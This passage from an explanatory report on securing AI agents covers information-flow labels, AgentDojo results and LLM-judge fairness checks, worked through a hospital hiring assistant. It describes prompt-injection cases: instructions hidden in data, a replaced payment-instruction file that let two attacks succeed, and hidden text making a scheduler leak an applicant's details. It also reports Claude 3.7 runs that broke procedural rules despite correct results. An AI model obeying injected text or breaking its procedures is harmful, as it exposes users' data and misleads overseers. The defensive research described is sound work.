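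Tracking labels correctly is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL changes a variable's label only if the program changes the variable. If a program sets a flag to "no" when a bank balance is low and otherwise leaves it at "yes", a flag left at "yes" still counts as public, although it reveals that the balance isn't low. They built a small programming language without this flaw and used the proof assistant Lean to verify that, in every program written in it, changing untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of trusted results, apart from whether the program finishes. An agent assembled from any parts written in this language has the same guarantee, provided that the initial labels are right and the program makes no exceptions to the label rules.

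The restrictions also block useful work. Researchers have measured this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks. FIDES is the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

| System and model | Tasks | Without label checks | With label checks |
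|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 (rerun by Garby and colleagues) | Banking | 67% | 38% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Banking | 65% | 53% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | All four suites | 53% | 29% |

These figures leave out the drop in task completion from separating planning from reading. An ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 99% of the banking tasks, so for FIDES the separation reduced completion more than the label checks did. The drop was smaller with o1, a stronger reasoning model. In SPA, the checks rejected about half of all plans, usually because a legitimate task, such as paying the amount on an invoice, needed untrusted data.

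Designers can recover some of these tasks by permitting exceptions. Garby and colleagues let their planning model endorse particular untrusted values before it has seen any outside data. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with label checks on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced a file containing payment instructions that the agent was asked to follow.

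In *APPA* (2026), Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues attach each exception to one exact tool call. Their system can also have a temporary copy of the agent read a risky document and return only an option from a fixed list. An attacker can still make the copy choose the wrong option, but cannot send back new instructions. The system completed 64–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Kravchenko and colleagues state that the system guarantees that releases are authorised and recorded, which is weaker than guaranteeing that secrets don't influence public outputs.

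Restrictions also accumulate as a system grows, because an agent that has read something sensitive passes the sensitivity label on with everything it sends. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" without running any language models. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator restricted about five percentage points more of the calls than direct links between agents did. But linking every pair of 20 agents directly would require monitoring 190 connections. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced label creep, but no layout eliminated it.

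Labels are especially crude for language models. *GIF* (2026) points out that any word a model reads may slightly affect any later word it writes, so requiring zero influence is too strict. It proposes measuring how much information flows instead, which would bring label tracking closer to privacy accounting.

### Checking the final output

If the parts are too complicated for contracts or labels, the hospital can check the final output. Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027) do this for fairness in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*. One model writes an answer, and a second checks it against 15 ethical guidelines without seeing the original question. If the second model finds a violation, a third revises the answer, and the check and revision repeat until the answer passes.

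They tested eight ways of assigning GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to these roles, using 262 prompts chosen to provoke biased answers. The judge rated every final answer as compliant with the guidelines, but this was inevitable because the cycle could end only with that rating. The number of violations found ranged from 221, when Claude filled all the roles, to 1,763, when Claude wrote the first answers and GPT-4o mini judged and revised them. The count therefore depends heavily on which models judge and revise.

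Repeated judging can also let errors through. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts an unfair answer 5% of the time, independently in each round, and the revisions never fix the problem. The answer passes within 20 rounds with probability 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. One answer in the experiment took 144 rounds, and over that many rounds such a judge would almost certainly accept an unfair answer. Parziale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of rounds in real use, though they did not set a limit in the experiment.

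Even a perfect judge could not verify equal treatment from one answer, because equal treatment depends on how the assistant would have treated other applicants. Tests on matched applications can only estimate this. An exact program that checks each output separately can guarantee simpler rules, such as a ban on emails that contain a date of birth in a recognised format.

A correct result can also come from a faulty process. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7, which reached the right result in all four runs on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the field. On every one of those tasks, at least one of the four runs broke a procedural rule.

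### Combining the designs in the hiring assistant

The table applies each design to five ways the hospital's assistant could fail. A dash means that the design offers no protection.

| Failure | Noisy access to records | Contracts on tool calls | Flow restrictions | Final-output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings reveal a past employee's record | Limited by ε | – | Prevented if the ranker cannot use the records | Likely to miss it |
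| Scheduler sends an invitation without approval | – | Prevented | – | Not visible in the invitation |
| Hidden text makes the scheduler send Ben's details to Ana | – | Only if Ana is not an allowed recipient | Prevented | Prevented if the checker recognises the details |
| An application talks the screener into a high score | – | – | – | Estimated by comparison with human reviewers |
| Older applicants get fewer interviews than equally qualified younger ones | – | – | – | Estimated with matched applications |

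The third row shows why the hospital needs flow restrictions as well as contracts. A label that allows only hospital staff to receive Ben's details would protect him. A list of allowed addresses would not, because Ana is an applicant and the scheduler must be able to email her. Computing the capability closure of the three agents' tools could help find other combinations that need a label.

Some of the designs support each other. The employee records are confidential, so strict label rules would make the ranker's output confidential too, and the scheduler could not use it. But if the ranker receives only noisy statistics about the records, the hospital can treat those statistics as public and use the privacy filter to track the privacy loss. Differential privacy then provides an exception to the label rules with a known limit on the harm.

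If a final checker compared the rankings with the original employee records, its verdicts would be new releases from those records that the privacy budget doesn't account for. The checker should use the noisy statistics instead, or work only with the current applications.

The hospital has only estimates for the last two rows. Hiding applicants' ages from the ranker would help a little, but a graduation year or a long career can reveal age just as well. If the hospital had an agreed metric for how similar two nurses are, it could use a fair classifier and a robust selection method to choose whom to interview, and equal treatment would follow from the guarantees of those two parts. It has no such metric, so it has to rely on tests of the whole assistant.
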